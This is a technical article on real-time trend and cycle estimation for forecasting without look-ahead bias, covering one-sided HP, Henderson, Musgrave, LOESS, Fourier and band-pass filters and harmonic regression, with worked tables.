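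Like its earlier version, the journal article *On Adjusting the One‐Sided Hodrick–Prescott Filter* (2026) proposes replacing the penalty of 1600 with 650 and multiplying the resulting cycle by 1.1513. This makes the size of the cycles more comparable. In annual US data from 1880 to 2016, the two-sided filter makes the credit cycle about 1.2 times as volatile as the business cycle. The ordinary one-sided filter gives a ratio of 1.7, and the adjusted one gives 1.2.

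But the adjusted filter is worse at estimating the final two-sided cycle. The table shows the correlation of each one-sided cycle with the two-sided one. For the last column, the researchers chose the penalty that maximized this correlation.

| Series | Ordinary one-sided | Adjusted | Penalty chosen for correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated random walk, penalty 1600 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.63 |
| US GDP, quarterly | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.64 |
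| US GDP, annual | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| US credit-to-GDP ratio, quarterly | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.86 |

For quarterly GDP, the best penalty for anticipating the final estimate was about 17,000, more than ten times the usual one. Getting cycles of a realistic size requires lowering the penalty instead. The higher penalty also leaves more slow movement in the cycle, which the filter is supposed to remove. The figures in the last column are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose each penalty on the same data they used to measure the correlation.

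Both goals matter less to a forecaster who only needs a useful input, because the two-sided cycle may not be what the model has to predict, and a regression will rescale the input anyway.

### Choosing the amount of smoothing

A one-sided smoother can still leak future data if the forecaster tunes it on the full sample. The smoothing parameter has to come from data available at the forecast date. The forecaster can set it once, using data from before the first test date, or re-estimate it at each forecast date using the data available by then.

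People usually choose the parameter that would have given the best one-step forecasts so far, either by squared error or by maximum likelihood. Proietti, in *Forecasting and Signal Extraction with Misspecified Models*, compares maximum likelihood with alternatives for when the model is only an approximation. One alternative minimises errors several steps ahead, which makes sense if those are the forecasts that matter. Another is leave-one-out cross-validation, which predicts each observation from all the others. I would avoid it for live forecasting, because it tests how well the smoother fills a gap with data on both sides.

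The error variance is often not very sensitive to the exact value of $a$. For the random walk in noise with a ratio of 0.05, the best $a$ is 0.2, but any value between 0.15 and 0.3 gives an error variance within about 12% of the minimum. With $a=0.1$, it is 33% above the minimum. Re-estimating $a$ every month is therefore unlikely to improve accuracy much on a stable series.

Conventional values, such as the HP penalty of 1600, can be much further off. Hamilton's estimates for US series are far closer to 1 than to 1600. With a penalty of 1, the one-sided trend puts about 77% of its weight on the latest observation, so it hardly smooths the data.

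### Averages that adapt

A long moving average works better in calm periods and a short one during sudden changes, so a fixed window is a compromise. An adaptive average instead varies the weight on recent data.

Shephard (2013), in *Martingale unobserved component models*, does this by letting the ratio of signal variance to noise variance change over time. The Kalman filter adjusts its weights by the same steps as before. Suppose the ratio is normally 0.05 and rises to 0.8 for one period. The weight on the next observation rises from 0.2 to 0.5, then falls to 0.35, 0.29 and 0.25 over the next three periods. Nobody observes the ratio, so Shephard runs a thousand or more Kalman filters with different assumed ratios and gives more weight to those that forecast well. *Causal adaptive intensity estimation for non-stationary point processes* (2026) applies a similar idea to the rate at which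 events occur, using the Kalman gain to set the width of an exponential average from past data.

Goulet Coulombe and Klieber's AlbaMA, short for adaptive learning-based moving average, uses a random forest, a standard machine-learning method, with the date as its only input. The method has three steps:

1. Draw a random sample of the dates with replacement, and split the timeline at the point where separate averages before and after the split fit the data best.
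2. Split each part again in the same way, until the blocks reach a minimum size. The estimate for a date is the average of its block.
3. Repeat this for hundreds of random samples, and average the estimates.

Nearly all the samples have a split at a clear break in the data, so the average changes abruptly there. Where the change is gradual, the splits are scattered and the average is smooth. In the one-sided version, the latest block always ends at the present, so each sample in effect produces a trailing average with its own window length.

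AlbaMA's weights adapted in US inflation data. For headline inflation, the weight on the latest month rose from 19% in May 2022 to 41% in July. AlbaMA's estimate peaked at 11.2% in June and fell below 4% within two months, while the 12-month average did not fall to the level of the short averages until June 2023. For core inflation, which leaves out food and energy, AlbaMA behaved like a 12-month average in calm times and more like a three-month average in the spring and summer of 2021.

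The researchers also measured how well each one-sided average matched its own two-sided version for nine US and euro-area series, using an $R^2$, which is 1 for a perfect match and can be negative. AlbaMA had the highest median in all three periods: 0.81 from 1963 to 2024 excluding 2020, 0.78 since 1990, and 0.75 since 2020. But for US headline inflation since 1990, it scored 0.51, below the three-month average's 0.57. Around the Great Recession, it scored 0.25 on that series, compared with 0.65 for the three-month average and 0.66 for the Savitzky-Golay filter, which fits a cubic curve to a moving window.

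This test is weaker evidence than it appears, because a method can score well by smoothing very little. An "average" of one observation would match its two-sided version exactly and score 1 on every series. The test also leaves out exponential smoothing. The researchers compare it with AlbaMA only in charts of inflation, where the two are close until the pandemic. Showing that AlbaMA helps forecasters would require comparing forecasts of the raw series.

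Adaptive averages also cannot tell in real time whether an unusual observation is an outlier or the first at a new level, and no other algorithm can either. During the 2008 fall in energy prices, AlbaMA's estimate of annualised US inflation went from 3.2% in September to −11.3% in December, and was back at its earlier level by the following summer. Goulet Coulombe and Klieber see this as a prompt response to a temporary shock, but a forecaster who used the December value as the underlying rate of inflation would have been badly wrong.

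### Which method suits which series?

The choice depends mainly on whether the series has a trend and how suddenly it changes.

| Method | When it suits | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Trailing average | Readers need to check the calculation, or the window can cover a full seasonal cycle | Moves when an old extreme value leaves the window |
| Linearly weighted average | Same uses, with less noise for the same delay | Takes longer to complete a jump |
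| Simple exponential smoothing | The level wanders without a lasting trend, or there are many series to update | Falls behind steady growth |
| Holt's method | Growth is steady, noise is low and the horizon is short | Extrapolates a one-off jump |
| Damped Holt | Growth will probably fade, or the horizon is long | Trails slightly on steady growth |
| Rolling spline or one-sided HP filter | The growth rate changes slowly, or the user needs a real-time counterpart to an HP trend | Overshoots jumps and creates persistent cycles |
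| Adaptive average | Long calm periods with occasional abrupt shifts | Mistakes an outlier for a new level |

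## What happens when LOESS is refitted each period on the data so far?

Refitting LOESS each month on the data so far, and storing only the latest fitted value, avoids look-ahead bias. The value stored for March uses only data through March, and it stays the same when the April figure arrives.

The analyst has to store the last value of every run. If the analyst instead refits once at the forecast date and trains the model on the whole refitted curve, the smoothed value for March will depend partly on the April figure, which the model is learning to predict. The training inputs would then be two-sided, while the input for the live forecast would be one-sided. The hydrologists' KN design has the same fault.

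The weakness of refitting is that every stored value comes from the end of a curve, where LOESS has observations on one side only.

### Refitting amounts to forecasting the missing months

Suppose a smoother fits a cubic to 13 months of data, with six months on either side of the one being estimated. For the latest month, the six later ones are missing. The analyst can fit the cubic to the seven available months and read off its last value, or use that cubic to forecast the six missing months and apply the full 13-month filter to the extended data. Proietti and Luati prove that the two procedures give the same answer. The forecasts lie exactly on the fitted cubic, so they add nothing to its squared errors, and it is still the best fit when they are included.

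These implied forecasts can be very poor. Suppose a series is 0 for six months and then 1 in the seventh, purely because of noise. A cubic fitted with the weights described below forecasts 2.6 for the next month, 5.2 for the month after, and about 31 for six months ahead. Refitting relies on these forecasts even though they are too implausible to publish. The smoothed value for the seventh month is 0.96, so almost all of the noise remains.

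Conversely, a set of one-sided filters implies forecasts of the series. Quartier-la-Tente (2024), in *Estimation en temps réel de la tendance-cycle*, a working paper from the French statistics office, shows how to calculate them. If the forecasts look implausible, the analyst should expect large revisions. Quartier-la-Tente traces the practice of extending a series before smoothing it to De Forest, who in 1877 told readers to plot the data on paper and continue the curve along its probable course.

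### How much weight falls on the latest observation?

Proietti and Luati study the Henderson filter, a close relative of LOESS that dates from 1916. Statistical agencies use it to estimate trends in seasonally adjusted data. Like LOESS, it fits a polynomial around each date by weighted least squares, choosing the coefficients that minimise

$$\sum_j \kappa_j\left(y_{t+j}-\beta_0-\beta_1 j-\beta_2 j^2-\beta_3 j^3\right)^2,$$

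and takes $\beta_0$ as the smoothed value. Henderson chose the weights $\kappa_j$ to make the trend as smooth as possible, measured by the variance of its third differences. With $h$ observations on each side, they are proportional to

$$\left[(h+1)^2-j^2\right]\left[(h+2)^2-j^2\right]\left[(h+3)^2-j^2\right].$$

For the 13-month version, $h=6$, so at the latest month the sum covers only the current observation and the six before it. The next table gives the leverage (the weight on the latest observation) for polynomials of different degrees. It also gives the share of noise variance that each filter keeps and its delay on a steady trend, both of which follow from the weights.

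| Fit to the latest seven months | Leverage | Noise variance kept | Delay on a trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.25 | 0.19 | 1.8 |
| Line | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0 |
| Quadratic | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Cubic | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0 |
| Two-sided cubic, six months later | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0 |

The two-sided filter removes 80% of the noise variance, but the same cubic refitted at the latest month removes only 6%, so its estimate for that month is close to the raw figure.

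The cause is the demand that the filter follow a cubic without error. To do so, its weights must satisfy

$$\sum_j w_j=1,\qquad \sum_j j\,w_j=\sum_j j^2 w_j=\sum_j j^3 w_j=0.$$

In a symmetric filter, the conditions on $j$ and $j^3$ hold automatically because the terms from earlier and later observations cancel. At the end of the series no $j$ is positive, so the terms from older observations can cancel only if some weights are positive and others negative. The latest observation has $j=0$ and adds nothing to the last three sums, so the easiest way to meet the conditions is to put nearly all the weight on it. A polynomial of degree six would pass through all seven points, so the leverage would be exactly 1.

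Lower-degree fits relax these conditions, which reduces noise but adds some bias. A constant fit lags a steady trend by almost two months, and a linear fit is off in level when the trend curves.

Waiting one month for the first later observation cuts the cubic's leverage from 0.96 to 0.46, and the next three observations lower it in turn to 0.43, 0.34 and 0.28. The choice of $\kappa_j$ matters far less. Proietti and Luati got nearly the same real-time filters with two other standard weighting schemes, one of which used equal weights.

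### US housing starts

In their opening example, Proietti and Luati smooth housing starts with a 21-month Henderson filter. By the formula above, the filter's leverage is 0.85 when it is refitted at the latest month, compared with 0.16 for the two-sided version.

Over recent years, the refitted values stay close to the raw monthly figures and far from the final trend. They jump often enough to suggest many false turning points. An analyst following the fall in construction after the 2005 peak would have had to decide each month whether the latest jump meant a recovery, and the smoothed series would have helped little more than the raw one. The final trend for the same months is smooth, so a forecaster who had seen only that curve would not have seen the problem.

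### LOESS uses a different window

The Henderson filter has a fixed bandwidth of a set number of months in each direction, so it loses almost half its observations at the end of the series. LOESS instead uses a fixed number of nearest observations. With 13, it covers six months either way in the middle of the series and 12 months back at the end. Its last value is therefore less noisy than one would expect from the Henderson figures.

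| LOESS with the 13 nearest months | Leverage | Noise variance kept |
|---|---|---|
| Line, middle of the series | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| Line, latest month | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Quadratic, middle of the series | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Quadratic, latest month | 0.64 | 0.61 |

The noise variance still rises two and a half to three times at the latest month. The extra observations are also older, so the fit responds more slowly when the trend turns. Proietti and Luati also tried a fixed number of observations with their own filters. They found that this had theoretical advantages, but it did not bring the real-time estimates closer to the final trend in their data.

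R's `loess` function fits a quadratic by default, according to R Documentation's *Local Polynomial Regression Fitting*, while the Python library statsmodels always fits a line. With the same 13 observations, the R default would therefore pass almost twice as much noise into the estimate for the latest month.

Both programs also set the window as a share of the sample, by default three quarters in R and two thirds in statsmodels. If the analyst refits on all the data so far, the window widens as data arrive. With the statsmodels default, it covers the 40 nearest observations after 60 months and 160 after 240 months. The share of the noise variance that remains in the latest smoothed value falls from about 0.12 to 0.03, but the smoothed series takes longer to react to a turn. A forecasting model trained on these values would have to learn one relationship from inputs whose noise level and lag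 keep changing.

The analyst can keep the number of observations in each local fit constant by dividing that number by the current sample size to get the share for each run. Refitting on a moving window of fixed length also works.

By default, statsmodels applies Cleveland's robust step three times, giving no weight to any observation whose distance from the curve exceeds six times the median distance. With a wide window, a sudden but real fall in the latest month can look like an outlier, so the smoothed series may not reflect the fall until later months are also low. R's loess function skips this step by default.

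### Accepting some bias

Statistical agencies have dealt with this problem for decades, since readers care most about the latest months. The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Australian Economic Indicators, Oct 1998* used approximations to the Henderson filter for the last three quarters of its trends, and the agency replaced the approximations once it had enough later data. Statistics Canada's *Statistical Methods Reference Documents* shows the trend as a dotted line for the current month and the three before it, because those estimates are more variable.

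The most widely used approximations come from John Musgrave, who derived them at the US Census Bureau in 1964. He gave up the demand that the filter follow a cubic, or even a straight line, and required only that the weights add up to one. Among such filters, he looked for the one with the smallest expected squared revision if the signal is a straight line with slope $\delta$ and the noise has variance $\sigma^2$. If $w_j$ are the two-sided weights and $v_j$ the one-sided ones, the quantity to minimise is

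$$\sigma^2\left[\sum_{j\le 0}(v_j-w_j)^2+\sum_{j>0}w_j^2\right]+\delta^2\left(\sum_{j\le 0}j\,v_j\right)^2.$$

The bracket measures how differently the two filters treat noise. The last term is the squared bias, which equals the squared slope times the squared delay. A steep trend increases the error from delay and so favours more weight on the latest observation, while a noisy series favours less.

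The answer depends on the ratio $\delta^2/\sigma^2$, which Musgrave's filters fix in advance. For the 13-month filter, the ratio is about 0.10, based on the assumption that the noise changes 3.5 times as much from month to month as the trend does. This filter has a leverage of 0.42 and keeps 0.39 of the noise variance, less than half as much as the refitted cubic keeps, but it lags a steady trend by 0.4 months.

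Quartier-la-Tente shows that the filter also exaggerates cycles lasting one to two years. It exaggerates some cycles of eight to 12 months too, which he counts as noise and which can produce false turning points. It makes a 12-month cycle about 10% too large.

Gray and Thomson (1997), in *Design of Moving-Average Trend Filters using Fidelity, Smoothness and Minimum Revisions Criteria*, set out to replace Musgrave's biased filters with ones based on the best unbiased predictions of the missing months. To their surprise, Musgrave's filters often had smaller revisions than the new ones. They went back to study Musgrave's work and developed a family of biased filters that generalises it.

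### Extending the series with a better forecast

If refitting amounts to using bad forecasts, one remedy is to use better forecasts. X-11-ARIMA, which Estela Bee Dagum developed at Statistics Canada, forecasts the series with an ARIMA model and then applies the two-sided filter to the extended data. Its successor, X-13ARIMA-SEATS, also uses ARIMA forecasts to extend the series by a year.

The two-sided estimate is a weighted sum of observations, so the best way to predict it is to replace the missing observations with their best predictions. Proietti and Luati note that forecasts with the smallest mean squared error therefore also give the smallest revision variance. The method assumes that the model describes the series well. The result is still a one-sided filter, because the forecasts are weighted sums of past data.

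For example, suppose the model is a random walk observed with noise, for which exponential smoothing with $a=0.2$ gives the best forecast. The forecast is the same for all six missing months, which carry 0.38 of the weight in the 13-month Henderson filter, so the leverage is $0.24+0.38\times0.2$, or 0.32. The resulting filter keeps only 0.23 of the noise variance, but it trails a steady trend by two months because the model has no trend term.

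Gray and Thomson point out that the ARIMA models in use mostly assume a locally linear trend, while the Henderson filter assumes a locally quadratic or cubic one. They consider this mismatch harmless in the middle of a series, but they see the higher-degree polynomials as a main source of large revisions at the end, which is why extending the series with simpler forecasts helps.

In a historical test, the ARIMA model too has to come from data available at each forecast date.

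### Fitting the filter to the series

Proietti and Luati generalise Musgrave's approach in two ways. They estimate the ratio from the data instead of fixing it, and they let the filter follow a more flexible signal. Each of their three versions assumes a signal one degree higher than the filter can reproduce:

- The linear-constant version expects a line but reproduces only a constant. Musgrave's filter belongs to this family.
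- The quadratic-linear version expects a bend in the trend and reproduces a line exactly.
- The cubic-quadratic version expects a cubic and reproduces a quadratic.

They tested the three on US housing starts, Italian production of electrical and optical equipment, and a survey of euro area order books. The quadratic-linear version had the smallest mean squared revision in the two European series and gave the best approximation at the end of the housing series. During the housing slump, it followed the decline better than the linear-constant version did and was far less volatile than the cubic-quadratic version.

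The linear-constant version gave estimates that were too high in recessions and too low in expansions, as its delay implies. Its revisions were especially large in the order-book series, which has frequent turning points. All three versions placed those turning points too late, though the quadratic-linear version did best.

These comparisons make the new filters look somewhat better than they would in live use. For each series, the researchers chose the ratio that minimised revisions over the whole sample, including the years they then plotted. A live forecaster can measure a revision only after the two-sided estimate exists, which takes ten months for housing starts. The advantage is probably small, because the researchers used several hundred months of data to choose a single number, and each version had it. A comparison with a fixed filter such as Musgrave's would be less fair.

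### Can a filter reduce both revisions and delay?

Dagum and Bianconcini (2015), in *A New Set of Asymmetric Filters for Tracking the Short-Term Trend*, report improvements on both counts. They start from a smooth formula that approximates the Henderson weights, cut off the part that covers the future, and rescale the rest to add up to one. An observation $k$ months old then gets a weight proportional to

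$$\left(1-\frac{3k^2}{b^2}\right)\left(1-\frac{k^2}{b^2}\right)^2.$$

The bandwidth $b$ controls how fast the weights fall. The two-sided 13-month filter uses $b=7$. For the latest month, the best of several methods tested was to choose the $b$ that matches the two-sided filter's gain as closely as possible, which gives $b=11.78$.

On 19 US economic indicators, this filter's mean squared percentage revision averaged 0.489 times that of Musgrave's filter, so the typical revision was about 30% smaller. In the 18 series with a turning point to detect, the new filters took an average of 1.22 months to show the turning point in its final position, compared with 2.06 months for Musgrave's.

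The formula gives some reason for doubt. With $b=11.78$, the filter trails a steady trend by 2.0 months, five times as long as Musgrave's, and the researchers report that it delays slow movements about four times as much. Their nine-month version trails by 1.3 months. A longer delay should make revisions larger in a series that grows steadily with little noise. Yet the study reports a ratio of 0.52 for US payroll employment, almost the same as for much noisier series.

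For the turning-point result, the researchers recalculated the whole recent trend each month and counted the months until the curve showed the turn at the right date. The count is at least one because their definition of a turning point requires one later month. This count differs from the delay in the stored values, and a model that receives only the last value from each run does not benefit from the recalculations. A forecaster could supply the last few values of each run as separate inputs, as long as every training example uses values from the run made at its own forecast date.

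The next table compares real-time versions of the 13-month Henderson filter. The "straight-line extension" fits an ordinary line to the latest seven months, extends it six more months, and applies the two-sided filter. This is the same as Proietti and Luati's quadratic-linear filter for a straight trend.

| Estimate for the latest month | Leverage | Noise variance kept | Delay on a trend |
|---|---|---|---|
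| Refitted cubic | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0 |
| Straight-line extension | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0 |
| Musgrave | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.4 |
| Extension by exponential smoothing, $a=0.2$ | 0.32 | 0.23 | 2.0 |
| Dagum and Bianconcini, $b=11.78$ | 0.22 | 0.18 | 2.0 |

The refitted cubic is a poor choice for almost any series, because the straight-line extension also has no delay on a trend and keeps half as much noise. The other filters are hard to rank without knowing the series, since the ones that keep less noise have more delay.

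Quartier-la-Tente compared these families on simulated and real series and, unlike Dagum and Bianconcini, found that their method increased both revisions and the delay in detecting turning points. He attributes this to the search for the best bandwidth, which is numerically unstable and can produce a poor filter. The two-month delay in the table fits his finding better than theirs. Dagum and Bianconcini have since proposed new two-sided and one-sided weights in *Monitoring the direction of the short-term trend of economic indicators*, and again report substantial gains over the filters that agencies commonly use.

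The approach that did best in his comparison is closer to Musgrave's. It keeps the polynomial filters but sets their parameters locally, so they can adapt when the trend steepens or the noise grows. This reduced both revisions and the delay in detecting turning points. Both can improve despite the trade-off between delay and noise, because a fixed ratio is wrong for much of a series whose behaviour changes.

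He also found that complicated local trends led to more revisions without earlier detection, and suggests that future work use degree two at most. For LOESS at the latest month, the leverage figures support using degree one. Changing R's default from a quadratic to a line cuts the noise variance from 0.61 to 0.35 with 13 observations, and reduces accuracy mainly when the trend bends sharply within the past year.

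## Which uses of Fourier methods are safe in live forecasting?

Refitting a Fourier low-pass filter or LOESS each month on the data so far removes look-ahead bias. But the latest value from the Fourier filter is usually even less reliable than the one from LOESS, because the filter smooths it together with the oldest observations in the sample. Two other Fourier techniques are much safer. A regression on sine and cosine waves of known period, such as a year, can forecast a seasonal pattern without using later data. A neural network can also apply a Fourier transform to its input window, because every observation in the window has already arrived.

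### The end of the series meets the beginning

A Fourier filter treats the series as a loop, so it replaces the missing later observations with the oldest ones. Pollock writes in *Filtering and Polynomial Regression* that this "seems like a bad idea".

Joining the two ends of the series into a loop does little harm if they are at a similar level. If the series has a trend, the loop contains a large jump where the ends meet. A sum of slow waves cannot follow a jump, so it passes through the middle of the jump and oscillates on either side, an effect called the Gibbs phenomenon. *Fourier Neural Operators Explained* (2025) points out that no finite number of waves can reproduce a jump exactly.

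For example, let a series rise in a straight line from 0 to 100 over 120 months, with no noise. The filter keeps the mean and the five slowest waves, so it keeps cycles of two years or longer. Near the end, the result is:

| Month | 99 | 104 | 110 | 114 | 117 | 119 | 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Series | 82.4 | 86.6 | 91.6 | 95.0 | 97.5 | 99.2 | 100.0 |
| Smoothed | 77.2 | 87.4 | 100.7 | 94.2 | 77.7 | 62.5 | 54.2 |

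The smoothed series is too low in month 99, too high in month 110, and then loses almost half its value in ten months. An analyst would see a collapse, although the original series has never fallen.

For a straight line from 0 to 100 with $N$ observations and $K$ waves, the last smoothed value is exactly

$$50+\frac{100K}{N-1}.$$

Keeping cycles as short as six months ($K=20$) raises it only to 66.8. A longer sample doesn't help either, because the number of waves longer than a two-year cutoff grows with the sample. With 240 months, the last value is still 54.2. *Continuous and Discrete-Time Filters* (2026) notes that the jump matters less for the estimated spectrum (the strength of each wave) as the record gets longer, but this doesn't hold for the smoothed value a forecaster needs.

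If the analyst refits the filter on a moving window of 120 months and stores the last value each time, the stored series lags a steady trend by 54.5 months and keeps 9.2% of the noise variance. An 11-month trailing average keeps 9.1% and lags by only five months.

Hartmann (2016) concludes in *ATM 552 Notes*, university lecture notes on analysing atmospheric data, that "Fourier methods are hopeless" for real-time filtering. His reasons are that the method needs the whole record before it can produce a single value, and that its problems are worst at the latest observations. He recommends recursive filters, such as exponential smoothing. I think he is right about the plain Fourier filter, but there are ways to treat the ends of the record.

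### What the repairs assume

Detrending removes a fitted line before filtering and adds it back afterwards. This works perfectly on the ramp, because nothing remains to filter. The method assumes that the trend is straight across the whole window.

The line can be a least-squares fit to the whole window, or it can join the first and last observations. Subtracting a line that joins them makes the ends of the window match almost exactly, but it relies on two noisy values. *DropoutTS* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on artificial series with an outlier at the start, a seasonal cycle that the window cut off partway, a curved trend, and a jump followed by a sensor failure in the last period. The least-squares line gave the smallest errors at the edges in all four cases. In the last case, the line through the end points missed the jump completely.

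Tapering multiplies the data by weights that shrink towards the edges. According to *Modern Time-Series and Spectral Methods for Analyzing Solar and Stellar Oscillatory Signals* (2026), this reduces the spread of power from one frequency into others but slightly blurs nearby frequencies. Tapering works well for estimating a spectrum, where the edges matter little. It is a very poor choice for live smoothing, because the popular Hann taper gives the latest observation a weight of zero.

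Mirroring adds a reversed copy of the series after its last value. The extended series then starts and ends at the same value, but the filter in effect uses past values in reverse order as a forecast. This flattens the smoothed curve at the latest date.

Padding extends the series with forecasts, as X-11-ARIMA does. The simplest forecast repeats the last value indefinitely. Fourier methods treat the padded series as a loop, which still has to return to its starting level, so Pollock proposes inserting artificial data between the end and the beginning.

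The table shows how these treatments affect the latest value in two noise-free series that both end at 100. One is the ramp, and the other stays at 0 for five years and then at 100 for five years.

| Treatment of the ends | Last value, ramp | Last value, step | Noise variance kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54 | 55 | 0.09 |
| Least-squares line removed first | 100 | 123 | 0.12 |
| Mirrored | 98 | 103 | 0.17 |
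| Last value repeated | 99 | 102 | 0.33 |

Detrending appears to work best until the level of the series shifts. The fitted line then runs well above the series at the end, and the filter only partly corrects the estimate. Mirroring is more robust. On a steady trend, it lags by about two months and keeps 17% of the noise variance, much like a five-month trailing average, which keeps 20%.

Climate scientists face the same choice when they smooth temperature records up to the present. The blog post *On Mannian smoothing* (Moyhu, 2011) describes three conditions that the climate scientist Michael Mann considered for the end of a smoothed curve. The curve can stay close to a known level such as the long-run average, level off, or continue without bending. Moyhu objects that levelling off is no use for estimating the final slope, because it fixes that slope at zero in advance.

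The third condition has a less obvious drawback. A common way to meet it is to reflect the series around both the final date and the final value. This pairs each past observation with an artificial future one, and each pair averages to the final value. Any symmetric filter therefore returns the latest observation unchanged, with all its noise. Mann (2008), in *Smoothing of climate time series revisited*, weights the three conditions adaptively, so the data help determine the balance among them.

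### Band-pass filters in economics

Economists often want to isolate business cycles from the slow trend and the fast noise. A band-pass filter does this by keeping only the cycles between two chosen lengths. *Measuring Business Cycles* (Baxter and King, 1995) presents a widely used one for cycles of two to eight years.

Let $a$ be $2\pi$ divided by the longest period to keep, and $b$ be $2\pi$ divided by the shortest. The ideal filter puts these weights on the current observation and on those $j$ periods away in either direction:

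$$B_0=\frac{b-a}{\pi},\qquad B_j=\frac{\sin jb-\sin ja}{\pi j}.$$

The band-pass filter's weights add up to zero, so it finds no cycle in a constant series. The weights also shrink slowly with distance from the month being filtered. *The Band Pass Filter* (Christiano and Fitzgerald, 1999) found that, for monthly data and cycles of 1.5 to eight years, they were still noticeably different from zero ten years away.

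Baxter and King cut the weights off at a fixed distance, usually three years, and add a constant to the rest so that they still sum to zero. The filter therefore gives no estimate for the first and last three years. A forecaster can use it without look-ahead bias, but the latest estimate of the cycle is three years old.

Christiano and Fitzgerald instead look for the weights at each date that bring the estimate closest, in mean squared error, to the output of the ideal filter. If the series is a random walk, the best forecast of every future value is the latest one, $y_T$. All the future weights then fall on $y_T$. Because the full set of weights is symmetric and adds up to zero, the future ones add up to $-B_0/2$, which leaves $B_0/2$ on $y_T$. The estimate of the cycle at the latest date is

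$$\hat c_T=\tfrac12 B_0\,y_T+B_1\,y_{T-1}+\dots+B_{T-2}\,y_2+\tilde B\,y_1,$$

where $\tilde B$ makes the weights add up to zero. Estrella (2007), in *Extracting Business Cycle Fluctuations*, describes the same filter more simply: repeat the first and last observations for ever in both directions, then apply the ideal weights.

This formula is one-sided only at the latest date. The asymmetric option in EViews, an econometrics package, produces a cycle that runs to the end of the sample, according to the manual page *Frequency (Band-Pass) Filter*. Every value before the last uses later data, so only the last value of each run is safe as a model input. If the series has a steady drift, the forecaster must first remove it using an estimate from past data.

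Christiano and Fitzgerald measured how well several filters estimate the latest value of the component with cycles of eight years or less. They divided the typical error by the typical size of the component, so a filter with a ratio of 1 does no better than always guessing zero. Their own filter had ratios of 0.77 for GDP, 0.78 for unemployment and 0.69 for inflation, compared with 1.01, 1.03 and 0.80 for the HP filter. Towards the middle of the sample, their filter's ratio fell to 0.14.

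They also tested a regression on sine and cosine waves that fit the sample length, which is the same as the Fourier deletion filter. On a model of monthly inflation, it scored 1.04 at the latest date, so even after removing the drift, guessing zero would have been more accurate.

These ratios come from models fitted to US data for 1960 to 1997, not from a record of live estimates. The comparison also favours Christiano and Fitzgerald's filter, because they built it to minimise this error and the HP filter does not aim for a sharp eight-year cutoff. The deletion filter does aim for a sharp cutoff, so its result is stronger evidence than the HP filter's.

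The random-walk assumption works well for the US series they studied, but they warn that it fails when changes in a series tend to reverse, as they do when a slow signal has a lot of noise. The filter would then treat one bad reading in the latest month as the new permanent level.

A smooth cycle in the output is also weak evidence of a cycle in the data. Hartmann warns that band-pass filters tend to make even noise look periodic. The Census Bureau's case study *The Correct Use of Band-Pass Filters in Economics* used a filter based on a fitted statistical model and found essentially no cycle where the mechanical filter had produced one.

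A better fit to the ideal filter does not guarantee better forecasts. Kamber, Morley and Wong (2024) cite their earlier finding that the BN filter forecast output growth better than the HP and Christiano-Fitzgerald filters. The BN filter is a one-sided method based on long-run forecasts from an autoregression.

### Regression on waves of known period

Fourier terms are safe when the calendar sets their periods. In harmonic regression, the forecaster describes a seasonal pattern of length $m$ with a few pairs of sine and cosine waves. If $n$ is the forecast date, the forecast for $h$ periods ahead is

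$$\hat y_{n+h|n}=\hat\beta_n+\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[\hat\alpha_{k,n}\sin\frac{2\pi k(n+h)}{m}+\hat\gamma_{k,n}\cos\frac{2\pi k(n+h)}{m}\right]+\hat e_{n+h|n}.$$

The subscript $n$ on the coefficients means the forecaster estimates them from data up to date $n$. The last term is a forecast, often from an ARIMA model, of whatever the waves do not explain.

Suppose a model with one sine-cosine pair, fitted to monthly sales through December ($n=12$), has a level of 1,000, a sine coefficient of 60 and a cosine coefficient of −80. The following April is month 16, so its angle is 480 degrees, which is equivalent to 120 degrees. The seasonal forecast is $1{,}000+60\times0.866+(-80)\times(-0.5)$, or about 1,092. This calculation uses April's date but no sales data from after December.

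According to its manual, Hyndman's R function *fourier* generates these terms using only the length and seasonal period of the series, not its values. In *Forecasting in R*, Hyndman uses the function to forecast Australian café spending 24 months ahead, with one pair of waves and an ARIMA model for the rest.

The method is most useful for long seasons. OTexts' *Dynamic harmonic regression*, a textbook section, explains that a standard seasonal exponential smoothing model must estimate $m-1$ starting values for a season of length $m$, which is impractical for daily data with a yearly pattern. Three pairs of waves need only six coefficients. The period does not have to be a whole number, so weekly data can use a yearly period of 52.18 weeks. A model can include several known periods. OTexts' *Complex seasonality* models five-minute counts of calls to a bank with periods of 169 intervals (a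 working day) and 845 intervals (a five-day week).

The main assumption is that the seasonal pattern does not change. If shoppers move their December purchases to November, the regression will adjust slowly because it weights old years as heavily as new ones. Re-estimating on a moving window speeds up the adjustment but makes the coefficients noisier.

The deletion filter also amounts to a regression on waves, but it takes their periods from the sample length. In the 120-month example, the periods are 120, 60, 40, 30 and 24 months only because these divide evenly into 120. If the analyst extended those waves to month 121, the forecast would equal the smoothed value for month 1.

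Picking the period from the full sample causes a subtler leak. In a sample of 120 months of pure, normally distributed noise with a mean of zero, 59 waves with periods longer than two months complete a whole number of cycles. On average, each wave explains about 1.7% of the variance, but the best of them explains about 7.8%.

Suppose an analyst picks that best wave, estimates its coefficients on the first 60 months alone, and tests the forecast on the last 60. The squared error will be about 3% lower on average than from always forecasting zero. This gain is false, because the wave was chosen partly for its fit to the test months. With a period chosen in advance, the error would be about 3% higher than from forecasting zero, because the two coefficients describe only noise. The forecaster can avoid the false gain by taking the period from the calendar or by searching for it again at each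 forecast date, using only the data available by then.

### Transforms inside a neural network's input window

Many neural forecasters apply a Fourier transform to the window of recent data they receive as input. The transform mixes earlier and later observations within the window, but all of them precede the forecast date, so there is no look-ahead bias. Future data leaked into Zeris's language model because its filter also covered the characters it had to predict.

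*FreqLite* (2026) splits the input window into frequency bands and forecasts each band with a simple linear model. Its survey of earlier work describes TimesNet, which uses the Fourier transform to find the dominant periods in each window. This is a legitimate way to choose periods from data. *RouteTS* (2026) converts the input's main frequencies directly into the forecast's frequencies, then transforms them back into a series.

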